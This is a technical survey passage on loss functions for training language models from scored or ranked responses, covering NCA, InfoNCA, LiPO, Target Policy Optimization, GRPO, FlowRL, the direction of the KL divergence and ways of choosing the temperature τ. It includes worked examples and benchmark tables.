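Whether a drop in the preferred response's probability is harmful depends on the task. In open-ended conversation, the probability may go to other good answers. In mathematics, the preferred response is often a correct solution among many possible wrong ones, so the drop is more worrying.

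Chen and colleagues proposed a second loss, NCA, to prevent the fall. It comes from a guessing game with one response at a time, drawn with equal chance from π* or the reference model. The player sees the response's score and guesses where it came from. The correct probability for π* is

π*(y) / [π*(y) + ref(y)]

and the model's prediction is σ(r), where r is the implicit reward. The loss for a group is

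−Σ [w_i log σ(r_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r_i)]

The term with w_i raises the candidate's probability, and the term with 1/K lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives r_i = log(K w_i). A candidate should therefore become more probable than under the reference model if its weight is above the average of 1/K, and less probable if its weight is below average. The best candidate's weight is always at least 1/K, so its implicit reward at this point is never negative.

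The table compares the two losses on the scores 8, 7, 5 and 2 with τ = 1. It shows the multipliers at the start of training, before multiplication by β.

| | Score 8 | Score 7 | Score 5 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, initial multiplier | 0.45 | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| NCA, initial multiplier | 0.23 | 0.004 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| NCA, final implicit reward | 1.04 | 0.04 | −1.96 | −4.96 |

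The final implicit rewards differ by 1, 2 and 3, as they would with InfoNCA, but NCA also determines their absolute level. The first step goes in the same direction under both losses but is half as large under NCA. If all the implicit rewards later drift down to −1, InfoNCA's multipliers still sum to zero and do nothing to reverse the drift. NCA's multipliers sum to 0.46, which raises the group's probabilities again.

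With two candidates and hard labels, the preferred response's implicit reward at NCA's optimum is log 2, while the rejected response's implicit reward should fall without limit. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of speech generation that includes this version of NCA, gives the same result. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward of log 2 makes the preferred response about 1,000 times more probable than under the reference model.

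NCA's optimal implicit rewards are consistent with a real probability distribution only when β = 1. Suppose a model can give just two responses, each with a reference probability of 1/2, and their scores are 1 and 0. With τ = 1, NCA's optimal implicit reward for the better response is 0.38. This corresponds to a probability of 0.73 at β = 1, but to an impossible probability of 22 at β = 0.1. InfoNCA avoids the problem because its constant C can take whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula with τβ is therefore exact only for InfoNCA, though the inconsistency may matter little in practice because the training responses account for only a tiny part of a language model's probability.

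Two later descriptions of NCA could mislead someone who implements it:

- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select the pairwise version in TRL, a widely used training library, and says that the terms penalising high implicit rewards prevent the collapse in probability. Those terms lower both responses' probabilities. The term −log σ(r) for the preferred response is the one that prevents its collapse.
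- *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) uses NCA for mathematical reasoning but defines the weights as a softmax of the implicit rewards instead of the external scores. Taken literally, this would give equal weights and a gradient of zero at the start, so the model would never learn.

### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both losses by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses per prompt. The DPO baseline paired the best response with one of the others, chosen at random. A second baseline paired the best response with each of the other three, and a third used all six possible pairs. On MT-bench, GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. AlpacaEval measures each model's win rate against a fixed set of answers, and the last column shows how often people preferred each model to the DPO baseline.

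| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

Both new losses did better than ordinary DPO on MT-bench and with human judges, though the judges liked the three-pair version of DPO about as much. The graded ratings probably contributed little to these results. At the default τ of 0.01, almost all the weight goes to the top-rated response, so the models mainly learned which response was best. The gain more likely comes from using all three other responses.

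A second experiment, which kept the best response and varied the number of others, supports this explanation. As the total number of responses, K, rose from 2 to 4, InfoNCA's MT-bench score rose from 7.38 to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52. AlpacaEval scores rose by less than two points.

For mathematics and coding, they compared the pairwise version of NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks:

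| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The preferred solutions became less probable under DPO and more probable under NCA, as the theory predicts. The larger model did much worse on some tests after DPO, with its score on the HumanEval coding test falling from 61.0 to 47.6.

NCA's ten-point lead on the smaller model comes mostly from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of school-level word problems, where its scores rose from 26.9 to 65.3 and from 35.8 to 74.3. On the other six benchmarks, NCA averaged 24.3, compared with 22.3 before training and 20.7 after DPO. The experiment doesn't prove that the rising probability of preferred solutions caused the better scores, since the losses differ in other ways.

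Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for reasoning tasks, where staying close to good solutions matters, and say DPO may be better for general instructions. The advice is plausible, but it is based on results from models that are now old.

Replacing the implicit reward with β log π(y), which omits the reference model, lowered InfoNCA's MT-bench score to 4.65 and NCA's to 5.82, both below the starting model's 6.45. InfoNCA's KL divergence rose from 0.47 to 4.39. Without the reference probability, the optimum is proportional to exp(s/(τβ)) alone, so it no longer favors responses that were likely under the starting model. Adding an ordinary supervised loss raised the scores to 7.15 for InfoNCA and 6.88 for NCA, still below their scores with the reference model.

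### Soft Preference Optimization

*Soft Preference Optimization* removes the reference model from the preference loss but adds a separate penalty to replace it. For a pair of responses, the loss is

−(1/a) log[ π(preferred)^a / (π(preferred)^a + π(rejected)^a) ]

where a is a positive exponent. If human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores s and τ = 1, this loss alone is lowest when π(y) is proportional to exp(s(y)/a). The exponent therefore has the same role as β in DPO, except that the optimum contains no reference probability. A larger a gives more varied responses.

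The added penalty is the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model, taken over all the responses the trained model could generate. According to the paper, DPO restrains the model only on the responses in the dataset, so its behavior can still change elsewhere. Estimating the penalty requires samples from the current model, which take a lot of compute to generate, so the method generates a batch at intervals and reuses it for several steps.

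In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 Turbo rated the basic version's answers above the starting model's 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent for DPO. Giving less weight to pairs in which both responses were improbable raised the figure to 61.6 per cent. These differences are small, and each figure is the best from several passes over the data, which tends to inflate every method's result.

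The choice of penalty had a larger effect. When the penalty covered only the dataset's responses, the basic version's win rate fell to between 54.1 and 59.9 per cent, depending on the formula. The formula that rewarded a high log-probability for the preferred response gave the lowest win rate.

The method also works when a rater has picked the best response in each group. The loss is then the same as InfoNCA's with τ close to zero, apart from the missing reference model and the factor 1/a. In an experiment with about 5,000 groups of four children's stories, GPT-4o chose the best story in each group, and a 110-million-parameter model learned from the choices. In 70.5 per cent of comparisons, its stories beat those of a model trained only to imitate the best ones. Imitating the top response is weighted supervised training with τ close to zero, so this result is direct evidence that lowering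 the probability of the worse responses helps.

### Losses from learning to rank

Search engines must rank a group of documents for each query, which is similar to InfoNCA's problem. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied losses from search ranking to language models, with the implicit rewards as the scores to learn.

They drew eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model. A larger reward model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The losses differ in how they use these labels:

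- The pairwise loss applies DPO to every pair and uses only which label is higher.
- The Plackett-Luce loss fits the whole ranking but also ignores the sizes of the gaps.
- The softmax loss has the same form as InfoNCA's, but divides each label by the sum of the labels instead of exponentiating it.
- The lambda loss multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a factor that depends on the gap between the labels and on the current ranking.

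The pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses treat the label groups (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) identically. The softmax loss divides each label by the group's sum, which gives weights of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 for the first group and almost equal weights for the second. This is the same as computing Boltzmann weights with the logarithms of the labels as scores and τ = 1, so changing τ would make the weights sharper or flatter.

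The lambda factor for responses i and j is

|2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| × |1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|

where ψ is the label and the ranks come from the model's current implicit rewards. If the model already ranks both example groups correctly, the factor for the best and worst responses is about 50 times larger in the first group than in the second. A near-tie thus has little effect on training. Unlike a soft label, however, a small factor only slows the growth of the gap between implicit rewards and does not give it a finite optimum.

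Liu and colleagues found that the lambda loss did better than DPO on summarisation and dialogue, and that its advantage grew with the number of responses per prompt. Ordinary DPO also improved when it used all the pairs in a group of eight instead of one. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, using all six pairs hardly changed the MT-bench score and did slightly worse with human judges. The two experiments differ in group size, the source of the labels and which models wrote the responses. LiPO's candidates came from the model that was then trained, while UltraFeedback's came from a mixture of models, so extra pairs may be more useful when they compare responses that the model is likely to write.

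## Training on responses sampled from the current model

A model can generate its own candidate responses as it trains, instead of learning from responses collected in advance. In each round, the current model writes K responses to every prompt in a batch, a scorer rates them, and the model learns from the scores. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. Because the candidates come from the current model, a new mistake soon appears among them and can get a low weight.

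### One round of Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour published his method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO), in April 2026. A round has five steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model, the "old model", and sample K responses to each prompt from it.
2. Score the responses and standardise the scores within the group, which gives u_i.
3. Take the old model's probability of each response and rescale these K probabilities to sum to one. The results are p_i^old.
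4. Multiply each p_i^old by exp(u_i/τ) and rescale again. This gives the target distribution q_i.
5. Take one or more gradient steps on the cross-entropy −Σ q_i log p_i. Here p_i is the within-group probability from step 3, recomputed for the model in training, while q_i stays fixed.

With the default τ = 1, the four scores from earlier and an old model that favours the worse answers give:

| | Score 8 | Score 7 | Score 5 | Score 2 |
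|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| exp(u) | 2.98 | 1.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Target | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Target minus old probability | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.31 |

Matching the target would raise the group's probability-weighted average score from 4.5 to 6.4. The best answer would still be only the second most likely, because it started with half the probability of the second-best answer.

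The last row also gives the direction of the first gradient step. To prove this, let ℓ_i be the log of the model's probability of response i. The loss then has the same form as InfoNCA's, with ℓ_i in place of the implicit reward:

−Σ q_i ℓ_i + log Σ exp(ℓ_j)

The derivative with respect to ℓ_i is −q_i for the first term and p_i for the second, so the gradient is p_i − q_i, the current probability minus the target. It is zero for every candidate only when the two distributions match.

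A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses to all prompts, so training may not match every target exactly. Even if it does, the next round has a new target, computed from the updated model's probabilities. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Listwise Policy Optimization* that if every round matches its target exactly over all possible responses and the scores stay fixed, each response's probability after t rounds is proportional to its original probability times exp(t × score/τ). Ten rounds at τ = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at τ = 0.1, and with enough rounds nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses. In repeated training, τ sets the size of each step and does not determine how varied the final model's answers will be.

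### The fixed multipliers of GRPO

GRPO multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by u_i/K, and this multiplier stays the same however far the response's probability has already moved.

Suppose one of eight responses is correct and the old model gives all eight the same probability. GRPO's multiplier is 0.33 for the correct response and −0.05 for each incorrect one. TPO's target for the correct response is 0.75, so its multipliers start at 0.62 and −0.09, in the same direction as GRPO's. When the correct response's within-group probability reaches 0.60, TPO's multiplier has fallen to 0.15, while GRPO's is still 0.33. Above 0.75, TPO's multiplier becomes negative and pushes the probability back down.

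GRPO needs other ways to limit how far the model moves, usually clipping, which ignores a token's gradient once that token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction. Many versions also add a KL penalty.

The two methods start in the same direction for a reason that Qu and colleagues prove in general. Let P_i be the softmax, over the group, of the log-ratios log[π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)], and let w_i be the plain Boltzmann weights of the standardised scores at τ = 1. The derivative of KL(P ‖ w) with respect to response i's log-probability is

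P_i (d_i − d̄), where d_i = log(P_i/w_i)

and d̄ is the average of the d_i, weighted by P. At the start of a round all the log-ratios are zero, so every P_i is 1/K. The standardised scores average zero, which leaves −u_i/K, the exact opposite of GRPO's multiplier. GRPO's first step therefore goes downhill on the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the Boltzmann weights. Later steps on the same responses depart from this, because the true derivative changes and GRPO's multipliers do not.

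The methods also divide their effort differently between easy and hard prompts. Kaddour analyses a case with ten possible answers per prompt, one of them correct, where the group contains all ten. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, both updates point the same way but have different sizes:

- GRPO: √(p/(1 − p))
- TPO: about 27p/(1 + 27p)

At p = 0.1, the update size is 0.33 for GRPO and 0.73 for TPO, and at p = 0.9 it is 3.0 and 0.96. GRPO's update is therefore nine times as large for the easy prompt as for the hard one, while TPO's is only 1.3 times as large. When many prompts share one step of limited size, most of the step under GRPO goes to prompts that the model nearly always answers correctly.

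### What the old-probability factor does

Taking logs of TPO's target gives

log(q_i/q_j) = log(p_i^old/p_j^old) + (u_i − u_j)/τ

The score gap therefore determines how much the odds between two responses should change. If the old model gave A a thousand times the probability of B and the two have equal scores, the target keeps the ratio at a thousand to one. Without the old probabilities, the target would make A and B equally likely, so B's log-probability would have to rise by 6.9 nats relative to A's, although B's score is no higher.

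The factor also matters when all the scores tie. Without it, the target is 1/K for every response, and the model learns to equalize its probabilities even if every response is wrong.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) redistributes GRPO's multipliers among the correct responses in a group while keeping their total the same. Its objective has a single optimum, at which every correct response has the same probability. This could help someone who wants many different solutions. Dropping the old-probability factor instead would even out the incorrect responses too. The paper's τ is a mixing weight, not a temperature.

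The factor causes a problem when responses are long, because the within-group probabilities depend on total log-probabilities, which can differ by tens of nats. Suppose the only correct response among 16 is 20 nats less probable than an incorrect one. The old odds against it are about 490 million to 1. TPO multiplies the odds in its favor by 62, but the target odds are still about 8 million to 1 against. The correct response therefore gets a multiplier of roughly 0.0000001, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

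Using log-ratios to the old model avoids this problem. Every response then starts at 1/K, and the target is the plain Boltzmann weights, as in InfoNCA with the old model as the reference model and β = 1. The optimum is the same as TPO's, because in both cases the log-ratio between two responses must change by (u_i − u_j)/τ. But the correct response in the example now starts with a multiplier of about 0.74. When TPO is applied to long reasoning, the concentration of the old within-group probabilities is worth checking before training starts. If one response has nearly all the probability, the log-ratio form is the safer choice.

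### Tests with sparse rewards

In Kaddour's hardest small task, a two-layer transformer reads a sequence in which each token has two possible values and must write it in reverse. It earns a reward only if the whole output is correct. A random guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being correct at length 7 and a 1 in 1,024 chance at length 10. TPO and GRPO sample eight responses per prompt.

The comparison includes two methods that learn from one response per prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older standard method that introduced the clipping used in GRPO. Delightful policy gradients (DG), from 2026, give successes more weight when the model considered them unlikely. The table shows the percentage of sequences with any error after 2,000 training steps:

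| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |
| DG | 33.8 | 58.8 | over 95 | over 95 |

In the first comparison, all the methods saw the same number of prompts, so PPO and DG had an eighth as many responses to learn from. In a second comparison, Kaddour gave PPO and DG eight times as many prompts. TPO still had the lowest error at every length. At length 10, its error was 19.0 per cent, compared with 48.7 per cent for GRPO.

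According to the paper, the second comparison changed only the settings for PPO and DG. Yet TPO's error rose from 7.4 to 19.0 per cent at length 10 and fell from 6.9 to 1.8 per cent at length 7. Either the results vary a lot between sets of runs or some other setting changed. TPO's lead over GRPO at length 10 is much larger than this variation, but TPO's exact error rates are uncertain.

Kaddour then removed parts of the method one at a time. One version left out the old-probability factor. Another kept the same responses and standardised scores but used the scores as fixed multipliers, without a target. At length 10, full TPO had an error of 7.4 per cent, and every reduced version had an error above 99 per cent.

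Training without the old-probability factor probably failed because groups with no correct answer kept pushing the model back towards random guessing, which has an error of 99.9 per cent. When the model guesses at random, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight contain a correct sequence of length 10. In all the other groups the scores tie, so the target assigns equal probability to eight wrong answers.

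Ma and colleagues also omit the factor in their method for image generators and robot controllers. Their target is the softmax of the standardised scores alone, and they compare it with the softmax of the model's log-probabilities for trajectories (all the random steps that produce an image or a sequence of robot actions). They skip near-ties, which avoids the most harmful cases. An earlier method for images, *TMPO* (2026), likewise normalises within the group to avoid a sum over all possible trajectories.

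Kaddour used length 8 and groups of 32 to examine why TPO does better. TPO's gradient rose sharply while the model was learning and was close to zero after about 300 steps. GRPO's gradient stayed large even after its error had levelled off at 12.7 per cent.

TPO was also less sensitive to the number of training passes over each batch of responses. Its error stayed below 2.3 per cent with 1 to 16 passes, while GRPO's was 4.3 per cent with one pass, 37.6 with two, 6.3 with four, 3.3 with eight and 1.1 with sixteen. A well-chosen number of passes brings GRPO close to TPO on this task, so part of TPO's advantage is that it needs less tuning. Larger groups helped both methods, but GRPO's error was lowest at K = 32 (4.4 per cent) and rose to 5.6 at K = 64, while TPO's continued to fall.

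The differences were smaller when rewards were more frequent. In one task, the model had to reverse a sequence of tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 16, and it earned credit for each correct token. TPO reached 1 per cent error after 102 steps, GRPO after 148, PPO after 259 and DG after 393. In another test, a network classified handwritten digits and received feedback only on whether each guess was right. TPO ended with an error of 2.9 per cent and GRPO with 5.9 per cent. Using TPO's scores as fixed multipliers instead of building a target raised its error to 7.2 per cent.

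### Tests on language models

Kaddour also trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 16 responses per prompt. The TPO and GRPO runs used the same settings except for the loss.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first. With Qwen3-1.7B, it reached 50 per cent accuracy about ten steps earlier. Both methods ended at about 85 to 87 per cent on held-out problems.

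The difference was much larger on graph colouring, a puzzle about giving connected points different colours. Qwen3-1.7B's average score stayed near zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with TPO. The DeepSeek model learned with both methods, but its score ended at about 0.96 with TPO and about 0.81 with GRPO. Results were similar on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

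The puzzle scores come from problems used in training, so they don't measure how well the models would do on new ones. Using the same settings for both methods makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a learning rate that suits TPO may not suit GRPO. GRPO failed completely on one model and partly succeeded on another of similar size, which suggests that settings could matter a lot.

Kaddour has not tested TPO on models above 1.7 billion parameters or on harder mathematics benchmarks, and names both as future work. TPO also can't learn from a correct solution that never appears among the candidates, and generating a group of responses takes as much compute as it does with GRPO.

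No one seems to have published an independent rerun of TPO. Kaddour's released code covers the small tasks, but its list of experiments includes no language-model runs, so anyone who wants to repeat the GSM8K or puzzle results has to write that code themselves.

The closest support comes from Qu and colleagues, whose Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) also fits the model to a Boltzmann target over each group. They tested LPO with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on number puzzles, mathematics, programming, and geometry problems with diagrams. They compared each LPO run with a standard method whose multipliers imply the same τ (for GRPO, the group's standard deviation), so temperature can't explain any difference between the two. LPO had higher average accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

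Unlike TPO, LPO uses log-ratios to the old model and averages them over the tokens of a response. The averaging weakens the property Kaddour considers important. If an update makes a 500-token response 5 nats more probable, its average log-ratio changes by only 0.01, and its multiplier hardly changes. Unless the models moved much further than this within a round, shrinking multipliers can't account for much of LPO's lead.

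In tests of LPO, Qu and colleagues kept the target but replaced the comparison within the group with the weighted supervised loss from the previous section. Performance on mathematics dropped severely.

### Minimum risk training

An older method from machine translation, minimum risk training, also uses the model's within-group probabilities. It maximises the expected score Σ p_i s_i directly, or equivalently minimises the expected error, and has no target distribution. The multiplier for response i is

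p_i (s_i − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score weighted by the current probabilities.

Suppose a group has two correct answers, A and B, each scored 1, and a wrong answer, C, scored 0. Their current probabilities are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and their multipliers are 0.081, 0.0009 and −0.082. A and B are equally good, but A's multiplier is 90 times B's because A is already 90 times as probable. The expected score is highest when C has zero probability, regardless of how A and B split the rest, so the objective does not prevent B's probability from falling to zero.

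If all the p_i are equal and the scores are standardised, the multiplier becomes u_i/K, as in GRPO. Adding a penalty of τ × KL(p ‖ p^old) makes TPO's target the optimum, by the same proof as for the KL problem in the first section. Minimum risk training, GRPO and TPO therefore differ mainly in what stops the model from moving too far.

### FlowRL and its learned normaliser

TPO's target covers only the sampled group, whereas *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a target over all possible responses, ref(y) exp(u(y)/τ)/Z. The reference model stays fixed, so repeated rounds do not keep sharpening this target as they do TPO's.

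Their loss for each response is

[ log Z + log(π(y)/ref(y)) − u(y)/τ ]²

which is zero for every response exactly when the model matches the target. A small additional network learns to predict log Z from the prompt. The squared loss is called trajectory balance and comes from generative flow networks, a family of models that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward.

With eight responses per prompt, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks:

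| Model | Before | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.7 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |

GPT-4o-mini also rated the variety of solutions to competition problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best. But the GRPO baseline looks weak. Training the larger model with GRPO lowered its accuracy on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0 to 19.0 per cent, while FlowRL raised it to 38.2. On AMC 2023, however, GRPO scored higher than FlowRL at both model sizes.

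The learned normaliser probably contributed nothing to these results. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote *FlowRL*, replaced the normaliser's output with random numbers. Average accuracy was 36.2 per cent with random numbers and 35.6 per cent with the trained network. The network also made training unstable. The size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 logged FlowRL steps.

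Random numbers can work in place of log Z because Z depends only on the prompt. In the gradient, log Z multiplies the sum of ∇log π(y) over the sampled responses. If the responses come from the current model, the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, since raising some probabilities must lower others. The value used for log Z therefore doesn't change the expected update, although a badly wrong value makes individual updates very noisy.

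In their own method, Liu and colleagues estimate log Z as the group's average of

u(y)/τ − log(π_old(y)/ref(y))

At the optimum this quantity is the same for every response, so its average equals log Z. The estimate needs no additional network and keeps the gradients about as small as GRPO's. On programming problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way had a Codeforces rating 144 points higher than a FlowRL model of the same size. However, the printed formula for the average uses total log-probabilities, while the loss divides them by the number of tokens. Unless an implementation uses the same units in both, the differences won't be centred on zero once the model has moved away from the reference.

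Dividing by length also changes the target much more than its purpose suggests. FlowRL does this to prevent very large gradients on responses of up to 8,000 tokens. If every response has 1,000 tokens, the loss is zero when

log(π(y)/ref(y)) = 1,000 × (u(y)/τ − log Z)

so the real temperature is τ/1,000. Liu and colleagues call the approximation mild when responses have similar lengths. Similar lengths do keep the exponential form of the target, but they don't undo the change in temperature. FlowRL multiplies standardised scores by 15, which corresponds to τ = 0.067. In a group with as many correct as incorrect answers, the optimum would then separate them by 30 nats per token. No model gets near that in training, so matching a soft distribution of rewards can't be the whole explanation for FlowRL's more varied answers.

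### The direction of the divergence

TPO's cross-entropy loss minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which penalises giving too little probability to a response that the target favours. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), penalises giving probability to responses that the target disfavours. The two divergences share an optimum, as RAML and reinforcement learning do, but within a group they approach it at different speeds.

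Return to the two correct answers and one wrong answer. Suppose the target is 0.49 for each correct answer and 0.02 for the wrong one, while the model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The multipliers are:

| Loss | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.41 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| Halfway between (α = 0.5) | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Reverse KL | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

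Forward KL strongly raises the probability of B, the neglected correct answer, at the expense of the dominant one. Reverse KL mostly lowers the probability of the wrong answer and raises B's only a tenth as much. If training moves on to new groups before B has recovered, B may stop appearing among the samples, and neither loss can then restore its probability.

The middle row uses an α-divergence, a family that connects the two KL divergences. Wang builds his method APO on it:

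D_α = [1 − Σ q_i^α p_i^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

The limit α → 1 gives forward KL and α → 0 gives reverse KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the opposite convention, so α = 0.9 in one paper corresponds to α = 0.1 in the other. It describes forward KL as keeping more of the original model's diversity but losing some precision.

APO compares plain Boltzmann weights with a softmax of log-ratios to the old model. Wang suggests starting near forward KL, so that the model covers all the good responses, and moving towards reverse KL only while the model is both confident and improving. If the model is confident but has stopped improving, the objective moves back towards forward KL. Another version adjusts α to keep the effective sample size at about half the group size.

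The choice made little difference in Wang's experiment. He trained Qwen3-1.7B on medium-difficulty maths problems with five methods: three versions of APO, an ordinary cross-entropy loss and a variant of GRPO. All five reached an average reward of about 0.6 to 0.7. Values of α below about 0.3 made the model's answers much less varied without clearly improving the reward.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is a better measure of whether a model has kept several ways to solve a problem than average reward, which can't show this. The forward version of LPO had a higher pass@k than the reverse version in 13 of Qu and colleagues' 15 comparisons. The forward version beat the standard methods in all 15, and the reverse version beat them in 11. In their tests of different group sizes, the reverse version was more accurate on a single attempt, so the better direction may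 depend on how many attempts users will make.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports findings that moving towards forward KL increases coverage of different solutions but reduces precision. It also identifies a problem with pass/fail scores. If the target gives wrong answers zero probability, as Boltzmann weights do in the limit τ → 0, the reverse KL divergence is infinite for any model that can still produce a wrong answer. Forward KL stays finite as long as the model gives every correct answer some probability.

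The direction of the KL divergence also matters in a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that a reverse-KL penalty led to a single style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty preserved several. That penalty was added to reward maximisation, so the result supports the general pattern but doesn't show which loss to use for fitting a Boltzmann target.

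## Setting the temperature

The scores and the loss do not determine τ, so whoever builds the training step has to choose it. They can base the choice on a judgement about how much one score point should matter, on recorded human comparisons, on how many candidates should share the training signal, or on how far the model may move. Each gives a way to calculate τ, and the results can differ widely. The examples below use four candidates with scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2.

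### Calculating τ from chosen odds

The log-odds of two candidates equal their score gap divided by τ, so one gap and one probability are enough to determine τ. If a lead of g points should win a fraction P of comparisons, then

τ = g / log[P/(1 − P)]

Suppose a response scored 8 should beat one scored 7 in 65 per cent of comparisons. Then τ = 1/log(0.65/0.35), or about 1.62, and the four weights are 0.58, 0.31, 0.09 and 0.01.

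This choice of τ also fixes the probability for every other gap between scores. At τ = 1.62, a response scored 8 beats one scored 5 in 86 per cent of comparisons, and beats one scored 2 in 98 per cent. If 86 per cent looks badly wrong to someone who knows the task, a one-point gap doesn't represent the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale. No single τ can correct that, so the scores need to be transformed before τ is set.

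For pass/fail scores, it is easier to choose the weight w that a lone success should get in a group of K:

τ = 1 / log[(K − 1)w/(1 − w)]

With eight candidates and w = 0.5, this gives τ = 1/log 7, or 0.51. If the group contains two successes, together they receive 70 per cent of the weight at the same τ.

The procedure needs no data, but it sets τ only as precisely as someone can judge the win rate. Someone who would accept any win rate from 60 to 70 per cent for a one-point lead would accept any τ from 1.2 to 2.5.

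### Fitting τ to human comparisons

If people have compared pairs of scored answers, their choices can replace the guess. For comparison n, let d_n be the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihood of all the choices is

L(τ) = Σ log σ(d_n/τ)

where σ is the logistic function. As a function of 1/τ, this curve has at most one peak, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the best value. The search fails in two cases. If the higher-scoring answer wins every time, the best τ is zero. If the chosen answers score no higher on average than the rejected ones, no finite positive τ fits, and the scorer is not measuring what the raters care about.

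Suppose raters judge 300 pairs, 100 at each of three score gaps. The likelihood peaks at τ = 2.63, which gives these predictions:

| Score gap | Higher-scoring answer won | Prediction at τ = 2.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 59% |
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 4 | 80% | 82% |

Comparing the last two columns checks the calibration. With 100 comparisons per row, each observed percentage has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so these differences don't indicate a misfit. If the higher-scoring answer had won about 62 per cent of the time regardless of the gap in scores, the size of the gap would be uninformative, and ranks would work as well as scores.

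The sample is still small, so the 95 per cent interval for τ is wide, from about 2.1 to 3.6. Halving its width would take about 1,200 comparisons. The comparisons must also not come from the reward model's training data. A reward model usually fits its training data better than fresh judgements, so estimating τ from that data would give too small a value.

### Aiming for an effective sample size

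The effective sample size of a group is

1 / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_K²)

The effective number of candidates equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when one candidate has all the weight. For the four scores, it is 1.04 at τ = 0.25, 1.77 at τ = 1 and 3.26 at τ = 4. Weighted supervised training at τ = 0.25 would therefore learn from little more than one of the four generated responses. InfoNCA and Target Policy Optimization (TPO) waste less at the same setting because they also learn from low-weight candidates, by making them less probable.

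The effective sample size never falls as τ rises, so bisection can find the τ that gives a chosen value for each prompt:

1. Pick one τ that gives too small an effective sample size and one that gives too large a value.
2. Try their geometric mean, the square root of their product.
3. Replace whichever of the two lies on the same side of the target, and repeat.

For a target of 2 and starting bounds of τ = 0.25 and τ = 4, the first trial is τ = 1, which gives 1.77. The next trials are τ = 2, which gives 2.49, τ = 1.41, which gives 2.11, and τ = 1.19, which gives 1.93. The search converges to τ = 1.27. It takes negligible compute, since each trial needs only K exponentials.

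Some targets cannot be reached at any τ, because the effective sample size cannot fall below the number of candidates tied for the top score. For a group of eight with five correct answers, it is never below 5. If all eight scores are equal, it is 8 at every τ. The search therefore needs lower and upper limits on τ.

The lower limit also guards against noise, because the procedure, like standardising, gives a tiny lead in a close group the same effect as a large one. For scores of 5.8, 5.7, 5.5 and 5.2, a target of 2 requires τ = 0.127, which produces the same weights as in the wider group.

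### Setting a limit on the KL divergence

In the KL problem, τ is the penalty per nat of divergence from the old model. One can set τ directly, or set a limit on the divergence and calculate the τ that keeps within it. Relative entropy policy search, a reinforcement-learning method from 2010, does the latter. Kaddour counts it among the closest relatives of TPO, though it needs a learned estimate of how good each action is, whereas TPO uses the scores of a group of responses directly.

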